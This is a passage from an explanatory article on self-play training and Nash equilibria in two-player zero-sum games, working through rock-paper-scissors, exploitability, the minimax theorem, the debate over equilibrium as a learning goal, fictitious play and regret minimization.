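# Self-play and the Nash equilibrium as the training target for two-player zero-sum games

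## What are two-player zero-sum games, Nash equilibrium and self-play?

Self-play is a method of training game-playing programs in which a program plays against itself, its earlier versions, or another program that learns alongside it. Researchers have used it for chess, Go, poker and Stratego, a board game in which neither player can see the ranks of the other's pieces. When a game has two players with opposed interests, researchers usually want the training to approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only their own. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to work out by hand.

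### The game and its payoffs

Two players each choose a gesture at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and matching gestures draw. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, player 1's payoffs are as follows.

| | Player 2: rock | Player 2: paper | Player 2: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Player 1: paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Player 1: scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

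Player 2's payoff is the same number with its sign reversed, so the two payoffs always add up to zero. This makes it a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. Chess also fits the definition after a small adjustment. Tournament scoring gives 1 for a win and ½ for a draw, so the two players' scores always add up to 1. Subtracting ½ from each score makes the sum zero without changing either player's preferences.

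Many two-player games are not zero-sum. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma, where two suspects serve two years each if both lie and seven years each if both confess. Their total prison time depends on what they do, so they share an interest in keeping it low, whereas players of rock-paper-scissors have no shared interest.

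### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. Machine-learning papers usually call it a policy. Rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so a strategy is just three probabilities. "Always rock" is a pure strategy because it puts all the probability on one action. Playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each is a mixed strategy. A chess strategy is much larger because it has to cover every position that could arise, including those the player never expects to see.

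Suppose player 2 uses the mixture of 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Player 1 can work out what each gesture earns on average:

- Rock draws half the time, loses a quarter of the time and wins a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.
- Paper wins half the time, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25.
- Scissors loses half the time, wins a quarter and draws a quarter, for an average of −0.25.

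Paper is the best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given fixed opponent. Player 1 gains nothing by mixing in other gestures, because the payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs of its parts, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. So some pure strategy is always among the best responses, and anyone looking for a best response in rock-paper-scissors has only three candidates to check. Neller and Lanctot (2013) make this point about pure strategies in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, a tutorial on an algorithm for poker-like games.

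A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. In rock-paper-scissors, no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If both players always choose rock, either could switch to paper and win every time, and if one player always wins, the other could do better by switching. It is an equilibrium for both players to choose each gesture with probability one third. Against that mixture, every gesture wins, loses and draws equally often and so earns 0 on average, which means neither player can gain by changing strategy.

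Playing each move with probability 1/3 is also the only equilibrium strategy for either player. Suppose player 2 chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. On average, player 1 then earns s − p by playing rock, r − s by playing paper and p − r by playing scissors. These payoffs add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all are zero, which requires r = p = s. If player 2 departs from equal thirds, player 1's best response therefore earns more than 0, leaving player 2 with less than 0. Player 2 could get 0 by switching to equal thirds, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to player 1.

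Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, "always rock" also earns 0 on average, so a player loses nothing at first by drifting towards it. But the opponent can then exploit the drift by playing paper more often.

The minimax theorem states that the highest average result player 1 can guarantee equals the lowest average to which player 2 can hold player 1. This shared number is the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least this result on average, whatever the opponent does, and *Approximate exploitability* (2020) notes that the guarantee holds whether or not the players can see everything in the game. The value is 0 in rock-paper-scissors, but it can differ in other games. In Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board, the first player always wins with correct play, so the value to that player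 is a full win.

### Measuring the distance from an equilibrium

A trained program will seldom hit an equilibrium exactly, so researchers need a measure of how far off it is. The usual one is exploitability: what a worst-case opponent wins on average per game when the two sides take turns in each role. Write u(x, y) for player 1's expected payoff when player 1 uses strategy x and player 2 uses strategy y. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define the exploitability of the pair as

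exploitability(x, y) = ½ × [ max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′) ]

The "max" term is the most that player 1 can earn against player 2's strategy y. The "min" term is the least that player 1's strategy x can earn against any opponent. A worst-case opponent earns the "max" term in player 1's seat and the negative of the "min" term in player 2's seat. Halving the total averages over the two seats, which cancels any advantage that comes from the seat rather than the strategy.

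Here is the calculation for three strategies, each used by both players.

| Strategy | Most player 1 can earn against it | Least an opponent can hold it to | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +1 (with paper) | −1 (with paper) | 1 |
| Rock 50%, paper 25%, scissors 25% | +0.25 (with paper) | −0.25 (with paper) | 0.25 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Always rock" is as bad as a strategy can be in this game, since paper beats it every time. The 50-25-25 mixture is much safer, but an opponent who knows it still wins a quarter of a point per game on average. Exploitability reaches zero only at an equilibrium.

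The score between two players is a poor measure of how close they are to a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always choose rock draw every game, but each would lose every game to a player who always chose paper. If one player chooses each move at random with equal probability and the other always chooses rock, the average result is 0, which is the value of the game, yet the pair has an exploitability of 0.5. A program that breaks even against its own copy may therefore play an equilibrium strategy, a strategy that loses every game to the right opponent, or anything in between.

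Papers define exploitability somewhat differently. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) uses the formula above. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) leaves out the halving, which would give "always rock" a score of 2. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines exploitability for a single player's strategy, as the gap between the value of the game and that strategy's worst-case payoff. Zero means the same thing under all three definitions, but other values are comparable only between papers that use the same one.

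### Hidden information and the need to randomize

Chess has perfect information because the players take turns, and both see the whole board and know every move so far. Poker has imperfect information because each player's private cards are hidden from the opponent. Rock-paper-scissors also has imperfect information, since neither player knows the other's choice when making their own.

Suppose instead that player 1 writes a gesture on a slip of paper and lays it face down, and player 2 then chooses a gesture without looking. The game is strategically unchanged. When player 2 moves, the game could be in any of three states, one for each gesture player 1 could have written, but player 2 cannot tell them apart. A player's information state is the record of everything that player has observed and done so far, and player 2's is the same in all three cases. A strategy assigns probabilities to the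 actions available at each information state, so player 2 has to use the same three probabilities whatever player 1 wrote.

If the slip is face up, the game has perfect information. Player 2 now has three information states and can win every time without randomizing, by answering rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. Player 1's value falls from 0 to −1, and Player 1 cannot raise it by randomizing.

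The same principle applies to chess, though with a less lopsided result. In a finite game of perfect information, one can in theory work backwards from the final positions, marking the best move in each position on the assumption that the opponent also replies with a best move. A player who follows the marked moves loses nothing by being predictable, because the opponent can already see everything the choice depends on. Chess therefore has an equilibrium without randomness, although the game is far too large for anyone to work through in full.

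In games with hidden information, opponents can generally exploit a predictable player. If a poker player bets with every strong hand and never with a weak one, an observant opponent will fold to those bets, and the strong hands will win little. If the player always bets with weak hands too, the opponent can profitably call. The player can avoid both problems by bluffing some of the time, often enough that neither always calling nor always folding works well for the opponent. Before the shared cards appear in two-player Texas hold'em, the opponent could hold any of 1,225 two-card combinations, and the player must choose one set of probabilities to use against all of them.

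Some decisions under hidden information require a mixed strategy, though not all do. A player with an unbeatable hand, for example, should never fold on the last bet. Rudolph and colleagues point out that some learning algorithms cannot represent a mixed strategy, because they estimate the value of each action and then take the best one. In rock-paper-scissors, these algorithms have an exploitability of 1 whatever they learn.

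### Learning by self-play

A self-play program starts with some strategy, often a random one, and uses it to choose the moves for both sides of a game. It records the moves and the result. It then adjusts its strategy so that actions that led to good results become more likely, or so that its estimates of who is winning come closer to what happened, and plays again. This cycle may run for thousands or millions of games. The opponent improves along with the program, and nobody has to supply expert games or an opponent of the right strength. In many versions, the program also plays against stored copies of its earlier selves. Researchers call the method naive self-play when a learning algorithm designed for a single agent plays against its current version, with nothing added to secure convergence. Whether self-play settles on an equilibrium depends on the learning rule.

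Self-play is nearly as old as machine learning. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported a program that learned to play better than its author in 8 to 10 hours of machine time. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features such as piece advantage and mobility. It learned by finding better weights and features. Samuel first had the program generalize from its experience while playing both sides, with little success, and then divided it into two players. "Alpha" adjusted its scoring after every move, while "Beta" kept the same scoring for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark. After three black marks, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a drastic change meant to get Alpha out of a dead end it had reached through small improvements.

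Alpha could adjust its scoring during a game. It compared its score for an earlier position with the score it later obtained by looking ahead from the current one. If the later score was higher, the features that had counted in Alpha's favour in the earlier position should get more weight.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) applied a related idea to backgammon, a two-player race in which dice determine the available moves. TD-Gammon was a neural network (a large adjustable formula) that estimated the chances of each possible outcome from a board position. During training, the network chose moves for both sides, always taking the one with the best expected outcome for the side to move. After each move, the learning rule shifted the network's earlier estimates towards the new one, and at the end of the game it shifted them towards the actual result.

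The network's weights were random at first, and early games could run to several thousand moves, against 50 or 60 in normal human play, but it learned elementary tactics within a few thousand games. After 200,000 games, a version with no built-in knowledge of backgammon strategy played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-designed features. Once Tesauro added those features to the self-taught network, it played much better than every previous program. A later version lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Forty games is a small sample for a game with dice, but experts also replayed difficult positions thousands of times with random dice and concluded that some of TD-Gammon's unusual moves were better than their own. Tournament players changed their openings as a result.

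Tesauro suspected that backgammon had been a lucky choice, because the dice expose the learner to a wide range of positions whatever its strategy. He warned that in a game without chance, a program might explore only a narrow part of the game and develop "some horrible strategy" that still gives consistent results against itself.

His worry raises the question of what self-play training towards a Nash equilibrium leaves out, whether about rare positions, opponents who make mistakes, or partners who learned to play differently. The question to answer first is why a program should train towards a strategy built to withstand the worst-case opponent when real opponents are rarely that strong.

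## Why aim for an equilibrium rather than for the best reply to likely opponents?

Designers seldom know exactly whom a program will face. If they did, they should train it to play a best response to those opponents rather than an equilibrium, since no other strategy would score higher against them. Suppose the designer of a rock-paper-scissors program expects 70% of opponents always to choose rock and 30% always to choose scissors. The best choice is then paper, which scores an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per game. If the designer has the two proportions reversed, the same program loses an average of 0.4 points per game.

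A program can maximize its expected result only against a particular opponent or a distribution of opponents, meaning a list of possible opponents with a probability for each. Rudolph and colleagues explain that researchers measure exploitability because identifying this distribution may take too many resources or be impossible, and the distribution may not even exist. For instance, a newly invented game has no established players to sample, and people who often face a strong program change their play because of it. Measuring exploitability doesn't require a distribution, because it depends only on the opponent that does best against the program.

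In two-player zero-sum games, a player who prepares for the worst case gives up a limited amount, because the worst-case opponent is one who plays well in their own interest. The mathematical basis for this is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In other games, preparing for the worst could mean giving up good results to guard against opponents who would never appear.

### The minimax theorem

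As before, u(x, y) is player 1's expected payoff, which player 1 wants to be high and player 2 wants to be low. If each player has a finite number of pure strategies and can mix them in any proportions, then

max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of u(x, y) ]

On the left, player 1 commits to a strategy first and player 2 replies in the most damaging way. On the right, player 2 commits first and player 1 replies. A player who commits reveals the probabilities but not the gesture they then draw at random.

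For any payoff function, the left side is never larger than the right. For every x and y, the least that x can earn is no more than u(x, y), which is no more than the most that anyone can earn against y. So player 1 can never guarantee more than a limit that player 2 can impose, which means that committing first never helps. Von Neumann showed that committing first never hurts either if players can use mixed strategies.

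Without mixing, committing first can hurt a great deal. In rock-paper-scissors, whoever commits first to a pure strategy loses, so the left side is −1 and the right side is +1. If the players can mix, playing each move with probability 1/3 brings both sides to 0.

The same thing happens in a less symmetrical game. Each player names a number between 0 and 1, and player 2 pays player 1 the square of the difference. If player 1 names a number first, player 2 copies it and pays nothing. If player 2 goes first, the safest number is ½, and player 1 answers with 0 or 1 and collects ¼. But player 1 can also collect ¼ when going first, by announcing that a coin toss will choose between 0 and 1, because player 2 then has no better answer than ½.

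### Two consequences for players

Let v be the value of the game, the number on both sides of the theorem. Take any Nash equilibrium (x\*, y\*). Each strategy is a best response to the other, so

min over y of u(x\*, y) = u(x\*, y\*) = max over x of u(x, y\*)

Player 1 can guarantee the first quantity, so it is at most v, and player 2 can hold player 1 to the last, so it is at least v. The two are equal, so both are v. Therefore u(x\*, y) is at least v for every y. This means that a player who uses an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game against any opponent, including one who plays irrationally or knows the strategy in advance.

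An equilibrium player therefore at least breaks even on average against anyone if the two sides take turns in each role. Rudolph and colleagues give this as one reason for using exploitability. Their other reason is that in practice, even a strategy with low but positive exploitability tends to win reliably in complex games, though this does not follow from the theorem. Against the 70–30 population above, equal thirds earns 0 where paper would have earned 0.4, so playing the equilibrium can mean winning less than possible against weak opponents.

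The other consequence is that equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, meaning that if a game has several equilibria, each player can use a strategy from any of them and the resulting pair is also an equilibrium. Suppose (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are equilibria, and player 1 uses x₁ while player 2 uses y₂. Player 1 earns exactly v, because x₁ guarantees at least v and y₂ allows no more. Player 1 cannot get more than v against y₂, and player 2 cannot reduce player 1's payoff below v against x₁. Neither gains by switching, so (x₁, y₂) is an equilibrium.

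If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth gesture, "stone", which behaved exactly like rock and drew against it, an equilibrium player would still have to choose paper and scissors a third of the time each, but could divide the remaining third between rock and stone in any way. One player might use only rock for that third and the other only stone, and they would still be in equilibrium. This helps self-play because two training runs that arrive at different equilibria have found equally safe strategies. Neither strategy's safety depends on which equilibrium the opponent plays, or on whether the opponent plays one at all.

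### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Two-player zero-sum games also have a computational advantage. Finding an equilibrium of one is a linear program, a problem in which one maximizes a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. In rock-paper-scissors, let player 1 choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. The task is to make v as large as possible while satisfying

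- p − s ≥ v, so that player 1 earns at least v against rock,
- s − r ≥ v, so that player 1 earns at least v against paper,
- r − p ≥ v, so that player 1 earns at least v against scissors,

where r, p and s add up to 1 and none is negative. These three checks cover mixed opponents too, because some pure strategy is always among the opponent's best responses. Adding the three lines gives 0 ≥ 3v, so v cannot exceed 0, and equal thirds achieves it. Larger games produce more lines of the same kind. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

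The method depends on the players having opposed interests. Player 1 can look for a safe strategy using its own payoffs alone, because player 2 gains whatever player 1 loses. In a general two-player game, player 2 has separate payoffs, so one has to find two strategies that are best responses to each other. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players, and Chen and Deng extended the result to two players.

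PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. A typical one is finding a dead end in a maze of one-way paths, where every junction has at most one way in and at most one way out. Someone who starts at a junction with no way in must reach a dead end, because the route cannot loop back on itself. But the maze may have exponentially many junctions, so walking to the end could take far too long. A problem in the class is PPAD-complete if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for all the others. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

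In two-player games generally, though not in zero-sum ones, even approximating an equilibrium can be hard. Chen, Deng and Teng showed that the problem remains PPAD-hard when the permitted error shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game. A learning rule that quickly got this close to an equilibrium in every two-player game would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly, so there is good reason to doubt that anyone will find one.

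This contrast does not make chess or poker easy, because an algorithm that is fast relative to the size of a payoff table is little help when the table has a row for every complete chess strategy. In games small enough to write down, self-play may be unnecessary. Sandholm (2007), in *Perspectives on multiagent learning*, notes that direct algorithms are often more efficient than learning, and that learning is useful especially when the rules are unknown or nobody knows a direct algorithm for that class of game.

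### Driving on the left or the right

The guarantee and interchangeability can both fail when the players' interests are not opposed. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a road with no rule about which side to use. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and each gets 0. Otherwise they crash and each gets −100.

| | Driver 2: left | Driver 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: left** | 0, 0 | −100, −100 |
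| **Driver 1: right** | −100, −100 | 0, 0 |

"Both left" is an equilibrium and so is "both right". But if driver 1 plays left, from one equilibrium, and driver 2 plays right, from the other, they crash. Each has chosen an equilibrium strategy, and each has received the worst possible result. (There is also a third equilibrium, in which both toss a coin and crash half the time.)

The safest strategy is not much help in choosing which side of the road to drive on. Driving on the left guarantees a payoff of only −100. Tossing a coin gives the best guarantee, an average loss of at most 50 whatever the other driver does, but any sensible driver would rather find out which side people use locally. The worst-case opponent here would wreck their own car to cause a crash, and it makes little sense to plan for that person. A best response to likely drivers is the better goal. Programs trained by self-play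 face the same problem when they have to cooperate with people.

Payoffs that add up to zero are not enough when there are more than two players. If we add a bystander who makes no decisions and receives 200 whenever the drivers crash, the three payoffs always add up to zero, but the drivers face the same choices and payoffs as before. Adding a bystander whose payoff offsets the other two turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game, so three-player zero-sum games can have both the coordination problem and the computational one.

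Many games mix conflict with common interest. In *Agendas for Multi-Agent Learning*, Gordon (2006) describes two people who go out together every weekend, one preferring football and the other opera. Each gets 4 points for attending their favourite event together, 3 for attending the other one together, and nothing if they go to different events. The safest strategy guarantees each about 1.7 points per weekend, while alternating between football and opera would give each about 3.5. Many learning algorithms guarantee only the lower figure, and Gordon argues that reaching it should not count as successful learning. He prefers algorithms that find an equilibrium where no other equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium meets this requirement, because any gain for one player is a loss for the other.

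### The case against equilibrium as a goal

By the early 2000s, researchers were trying to extend learning algorithms from two-player zero-sum games to games in general. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) reviewed these attempts critically in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. One of the zero-sum algorithms was Littman's minimax-Q (1994), which estimates the value of each combination of the two players' actions in each situation, and then values the situation at the most the learner can guarantee there. Littman and Szepesvári proved that, with enough exploration, these estimates converge to the correct values in any zero-sum game. Hu and Wellman's Nash-Q replaced the guaranteed amount with the payoff at a Nash equilibrium to handle other games as well.

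A general game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the players would need some outside source to tell them which to use. Shoham and colleagues objected that this left unclear why the players should use learning to coordinate at all. The proof that Nash-Q converges covered only games much like those with fully opposed or fully shared interests. Shoham and colleagues traced the problem to the fact that a Nash equilibrium strategy "has no prescriptive force", whereas a strategy that maximizes a player's guaranteed payoff gives the player a reason to use it. This is a serious objection to Nash-Q, but it does not apply to two-player zero-sum games, where every equilibrium strategy also maximizes the guaranteed payoff. Their survey described the zero-sum results as unproblematic.

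The same researchers made a broader argument in Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2007 with several replies. They criticized the "default blind adoption of equilibria" in complex games. One of their main examples was a zero-sum game, rock-paper-scissors, where they said equilibrium players never win championships. Andrew Bergel, who won a championship with 495 entrants in Toronto in October 2005, said that he read his competitors' minds and did not plan his throws before meeting them.

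Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, shared the worry about a "rush to equilibrium" but doubted that the tournament supported it. They replied that there is no reason to expect the winner to be an equilibrium player, and that the better test is whether the population as a whole resembles an equilibrium. To show that it does not, one would have to find a strategy that earns more on average against the actual entrants.

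Some arithmetic supports their doubt. A player who chooses each gesture with probability one third has an even chance in every match, whoever the opponent is. If the championship was a straight knockout, eliminating 494 people would have taken about nine rounds, so this player would have had roughly a 1 in 500 chance of the title. That is also the average entrant's chance, so it would not be surprising if equilibrium players hardly ever won. But someone who could win 60% of matches by reading opponents would have had about a 1 in 100 chance. A contest with 495 entrants and one title rewards players for beating weak opponents by as much as possible, and an equilibrium strategy is not designed to do that.

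Shoham and colleagues also argued that equilibria are a poor guide when a game is too complex for players to consider every strategy. Even repeated rock-paper-scissors is this complex, because a strategy can make each throw depend on all the previous ones. They still expected two players who repeated the game for long enough to drift towards playing each move a third of the time, especially if the players were computer programs, which can easily choose at random. They also conceded that approximate equilibria had helped researchers build poker programs.

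In another of their examples, a player can gain by abandoning the action that looks best. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Player 1: down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Player 1 earns one point more by playing down, whatever player 2 does. But if player 1 always plays down, player 2 will learn to play left, and they will get 2 and 1 points respectively. If player 1 keeps playing up, player 2 will learn to play right, and they will get 3 and 2. Player 1 has in effect taught player 2 to play in a way that benefits both. No outcome of a two-player zero-sum game benefits both players. A player may still lure a careless opponent into a mistake, but an opponent who keeps to an equilibrium strategy will average at least the value of the game.

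In place of equilibrium, Shoham and colleagues proposed judging an agent by how well it does against a chosen class of opponents. One version of this standard, from earlier work by Powers and Shoham, has three requirements:

- Against the chosen class, the agent must earn close to the most possible.
- Against anyone else, it must earn close to the amount it could have guaranteed itself.
- It must do well against copies of itself.

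In a two-player zero-sum game, the most an agent can guarantee itself is the value of the game. The critics' standard therefore includes the protection of an equilibrium strategy and adds a requirement for higher winnings. It is a better goal than equilibrium when designers can specify the opponents they expect and can find an algorithm that meets all three requirements.

One objection that does apply to zero-sum games is that they may be too large for anyone to find an equilibrium. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, gave the example of simulated robot soccer, where each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents, sees only part of what is happening, and makes a decision ten times a second. The two teams have opposed interests, but Stone saw little hope of finding any equilibrium with the methods of the time, and thought that describing the problem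 in terms of game theory did little to help solve it. This objection is about feasibility, so an equilibrium between the two teams could still be a sensible target if someone had a practical way to approximate it.

Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, defended the equilibrium on different grounds. They considered populations in which a strategy becomes more common when it earns more than average. If such a population settles at a mixture of strategies and returns to it after any small disturbance, that mixture is a Nash equilibrium. They concluded that equilibria matter more than the critics had allowed, because groups of learners tend to end up there. The argument is weakest for games like rock-paper-scissors, where the proportions of rock, paper and scissors players circle around the equilibrium of equal thirds. Learners can therefore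 keep adjusting towards whatever currently earns more without ever reaching it.

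## How can playing against oneself lead to an equilibrium?

If two players keep taking small steps towards whatever currently gives them a higher payoff, they can circle an equilibrium or, worse, move steadily away from it.

Suppose player 1 chooses a number x, player 2 chooses a number y, and player 2 pays player 1 the product xy. The equilibrium is (0, 0), because if either player chooses 0, the other cannot change the payment. The game is closely related to matching pennies, in which player 1 wins a point if two coins match and loses a point if they differ. If the players show heads with probabilities ½ + x and ½ + y, player 1's average payoff is 4xy.

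Now let both players learn by gradient steps, meaning that each changes their own number slightly in whichever direction would help if the other number stayed put. A small increase in x changes the payoff in proportion to y, so player 1 adds a fraction of y to x. Player 2 wants the payoff to fall, and so subtracts the same fraction of x from y. With a step size of 0.1, the new numbers are

x′ = x + 0.1y and y′ = y − 0.1x

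Starting from (1, 0), the players move to (1, −0.1), then (0.99, −0.2), then (0.97, −0.299). Their squared distance from the equilibrium after any step is

(x + 0.1y)² + (y − 0.1x)² = 1.01 × (x² + y²)

so it grows by 1% a step wherever they are. After 100 steps the distance itself is about 1.64 times what it was. A smaller step size slows the spiral but never turns it inward. Rudolph and colleagues note that policy gradient methods, which shift probability towards actions that led to better results, generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in naive self-play for the same sort of reason.

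The average of the players' first 100 positions is much closer to the equilibrium, at about (−0.08, −0.24), or roughly 0.26 away, because positions on opposite sides of the spiral largely cancel. With a fixed step size, the spiral eventually grows too fast for averaging to compensate, but other learning rules prevent this.

### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed one such rule, fictitious play, in 1951. In every round, each player chooses a best response to the opponent's past actions, weighted by how often the opponent has played each one.

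Here are nine rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The last three columns give the total each gesture would have earned against the opponent's throws through that round. In the next round, both players choose the gesture with the highest total, breaking ties in the order rock, paper, scissors.

| Round | Both players choose | Rock's total | Paper's total | Scissors' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
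| 2 | paper | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | paper | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | paper | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | scissors | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | scissors | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 7 | scissors | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 8 | scissors | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 9 | scissors | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Each player has now chosen rock once, paper three times and scissors five times. Rock would earn 2/9 of a point per game against a player who mixed the gestures in these proportions, so the exploitability of the average strategy is about 0.22. Each player then chooses rock seven more times, paper nine more times and scissors eleven more times. After 36 rounds the counts are 8, 12 and 16, and the exploitability has halved to about 0.11.

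The average improves because the highest total grows slowly. A gesture only draws against itself, so while both players repeat it, its total stays fixed and the total of the gesture that beats it climbs. The highest total can rise only when the players switch, and the switches become rarer. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, derives the full pattern of play and shows that each run of a gesture is two rounds longer than the last. This implies that whenever a run of scissors ends, the exploitability is 2/(3√t) after t rounds of play. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 4,400 rounds, and reducing it to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many.

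The players never randomize. In every round, each uses a pure strategy that would lose every game to the right opponent. Only the frequencies of their moves, counted over all rounds so far, approach one third each.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average strategies in fictitious play approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. In other games, fictitious play can cycle forever. Her proof also gives a very weak bound on the error after t rounds, which shrinks like t raised to the power −1/(m + n − 2) when the players have m and n actions. With ten actions each, halving this bound takes 2¹⁸, or about 260,000, times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, so halving it would take only four times as many rounds.

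The conjecture was disproved in stages. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found games with much slower convergence, but only if an adversary breaks ties between best responses. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, argued that the conjecture probably held for a fixed tie-breaking rule and proved it for a class of games that includes the one in the counterexample. Wang then built a game with ten actions per player in which the error shrinks only like t^(−1/3), although no ties occur after the first round. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long stretch before moving to the next, and the copies interact so that each stretch undoes progress made in the others.

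Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to every whole number k ≥ 2. For each k, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the error shrinks like t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. For k = 8, the game has 76 actions per player, and halving the error takes 256 times as many rounds. They checked the construction with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. So no single power of t describes the speed of fictitious play in all games. These games are contrived, and nobody has a general description of the games in which Karlin's rate holds.

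### From small regret to small exploitability

Fictitious play is one instance of a more general result about regret. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by always playing the single strategy that was best in hindsight.

Suppose two players play T games, using strategies xₜ and yₜ in game t. As before, u is the payoff to player 1. Their average regrets per game are

R₁ = [max over x of (1/T) Σ u(x, yₜ)] − (1/T) Σ u(xₜ, yₜ)

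R₂ = (1/T) Σ u(xₜ, yₜ) − [min over y of (1/T) Σ u(xₜ, y)]

where Σ means the sum over all T games. Player 1's regret compares the best fixed x with what player 1 actually earned. Player 2 wants u to be low, which reverses the signs.

When we add the two regrets, the amount the players actually earned cancels, because player 1's earnings are player 2's losses. This leaves

R₁ + R₂ = [max over x of (1/T) Σ u(x, yₜ)] − [min over y of (1/T) Σ u(xₜ, y)]

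Playing x against y₁, y₂ and so on in turn earns the same on average as playing x against a mixture that draws one of those strategies at random. Call that mixture ȳ, and the corresponding mixture of player 1's strategies x̄. Then

R₁ + R₂ = [max over x of u(x, ȳ)] − [min over y of u(x̄, y)] = 2 × exploitability(x̄, ȳ)

The exploitability of the average strategies therefore equals the mean of the two players' average regrets. If both average regrets fall below 0.01, so does the exploitability. The nine rounds of fictitious play are consistent with this. Every round was a draw, but always choosing rock would have earned each player 2 points, so each player's average regret is 2/9.

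The result depends on the players having opposed interests, since otherwise their earnings do not cancel. Suppose the two drivers from the earlier example both keep left on three days out of four and both keep right on the fourth. They never crash, so neither has any regret. But if each driver independently kept left with probability 75%, which is their average strategy, they would crash on 37.5% of days, and either could do better by always keeping left.

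The result also guarantees nothing about the last iterate, the strategy a player holds when training stops. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both choose rock, then both paper, then both scissors, and repeat the cycle. After every third round, their regrets are zero and their average strategies form an equilibrium, but each strategy they used has an exploitability of 1. A designer who trains a program this way therefore has to track the average strategy and use it.

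In a game with several decisions, this average weights each strategy's probabilities at a decision in proportion to how often that strategy's own actions lead there. Suppose a poker player used two strategies equally often. One reached a certain decision 90% of the time and always called there, while the other reached it 10% of the time and always folded. The average strategy should call there 90% of the time, not 50%, because nine out of ten of the player's visits came from the strategy that calls.

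A designer can avoid averaging by altering the game so that the players spiral inward. In the xy game, suppose a small penalty for straying from 0 pulls each player towards it, shrinking their own number by 1% at every step, so that x′ = 0.99x + 0.1y and y′ = 0.99y − 0.1x. Each step then multiplies the squared distance by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so it falls by about 1% instead of rising by 1%. Rudolph and colleagues describe a family of methods that add such a pull and aim for convergence in the last iterate, and trace it to work by Perolat and colleagues in 2021. The xy game makes this look easier than it usually is, because the pull is towards the equilibrium itself. A pull towards some other strategy generally moves the point where the players settle, so the designer has to weaken the pull or move its target during training.

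### Regret matching

To use the general result, a player needs a way to keep regret small. Fictitious play does not do this against every opponent, because someone who knows the rule can predict each throw and win every round. Regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, chooses each action with probability proportional to its accumulated regret, ignoring actions with negative regret. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses among all actions with equal probability.

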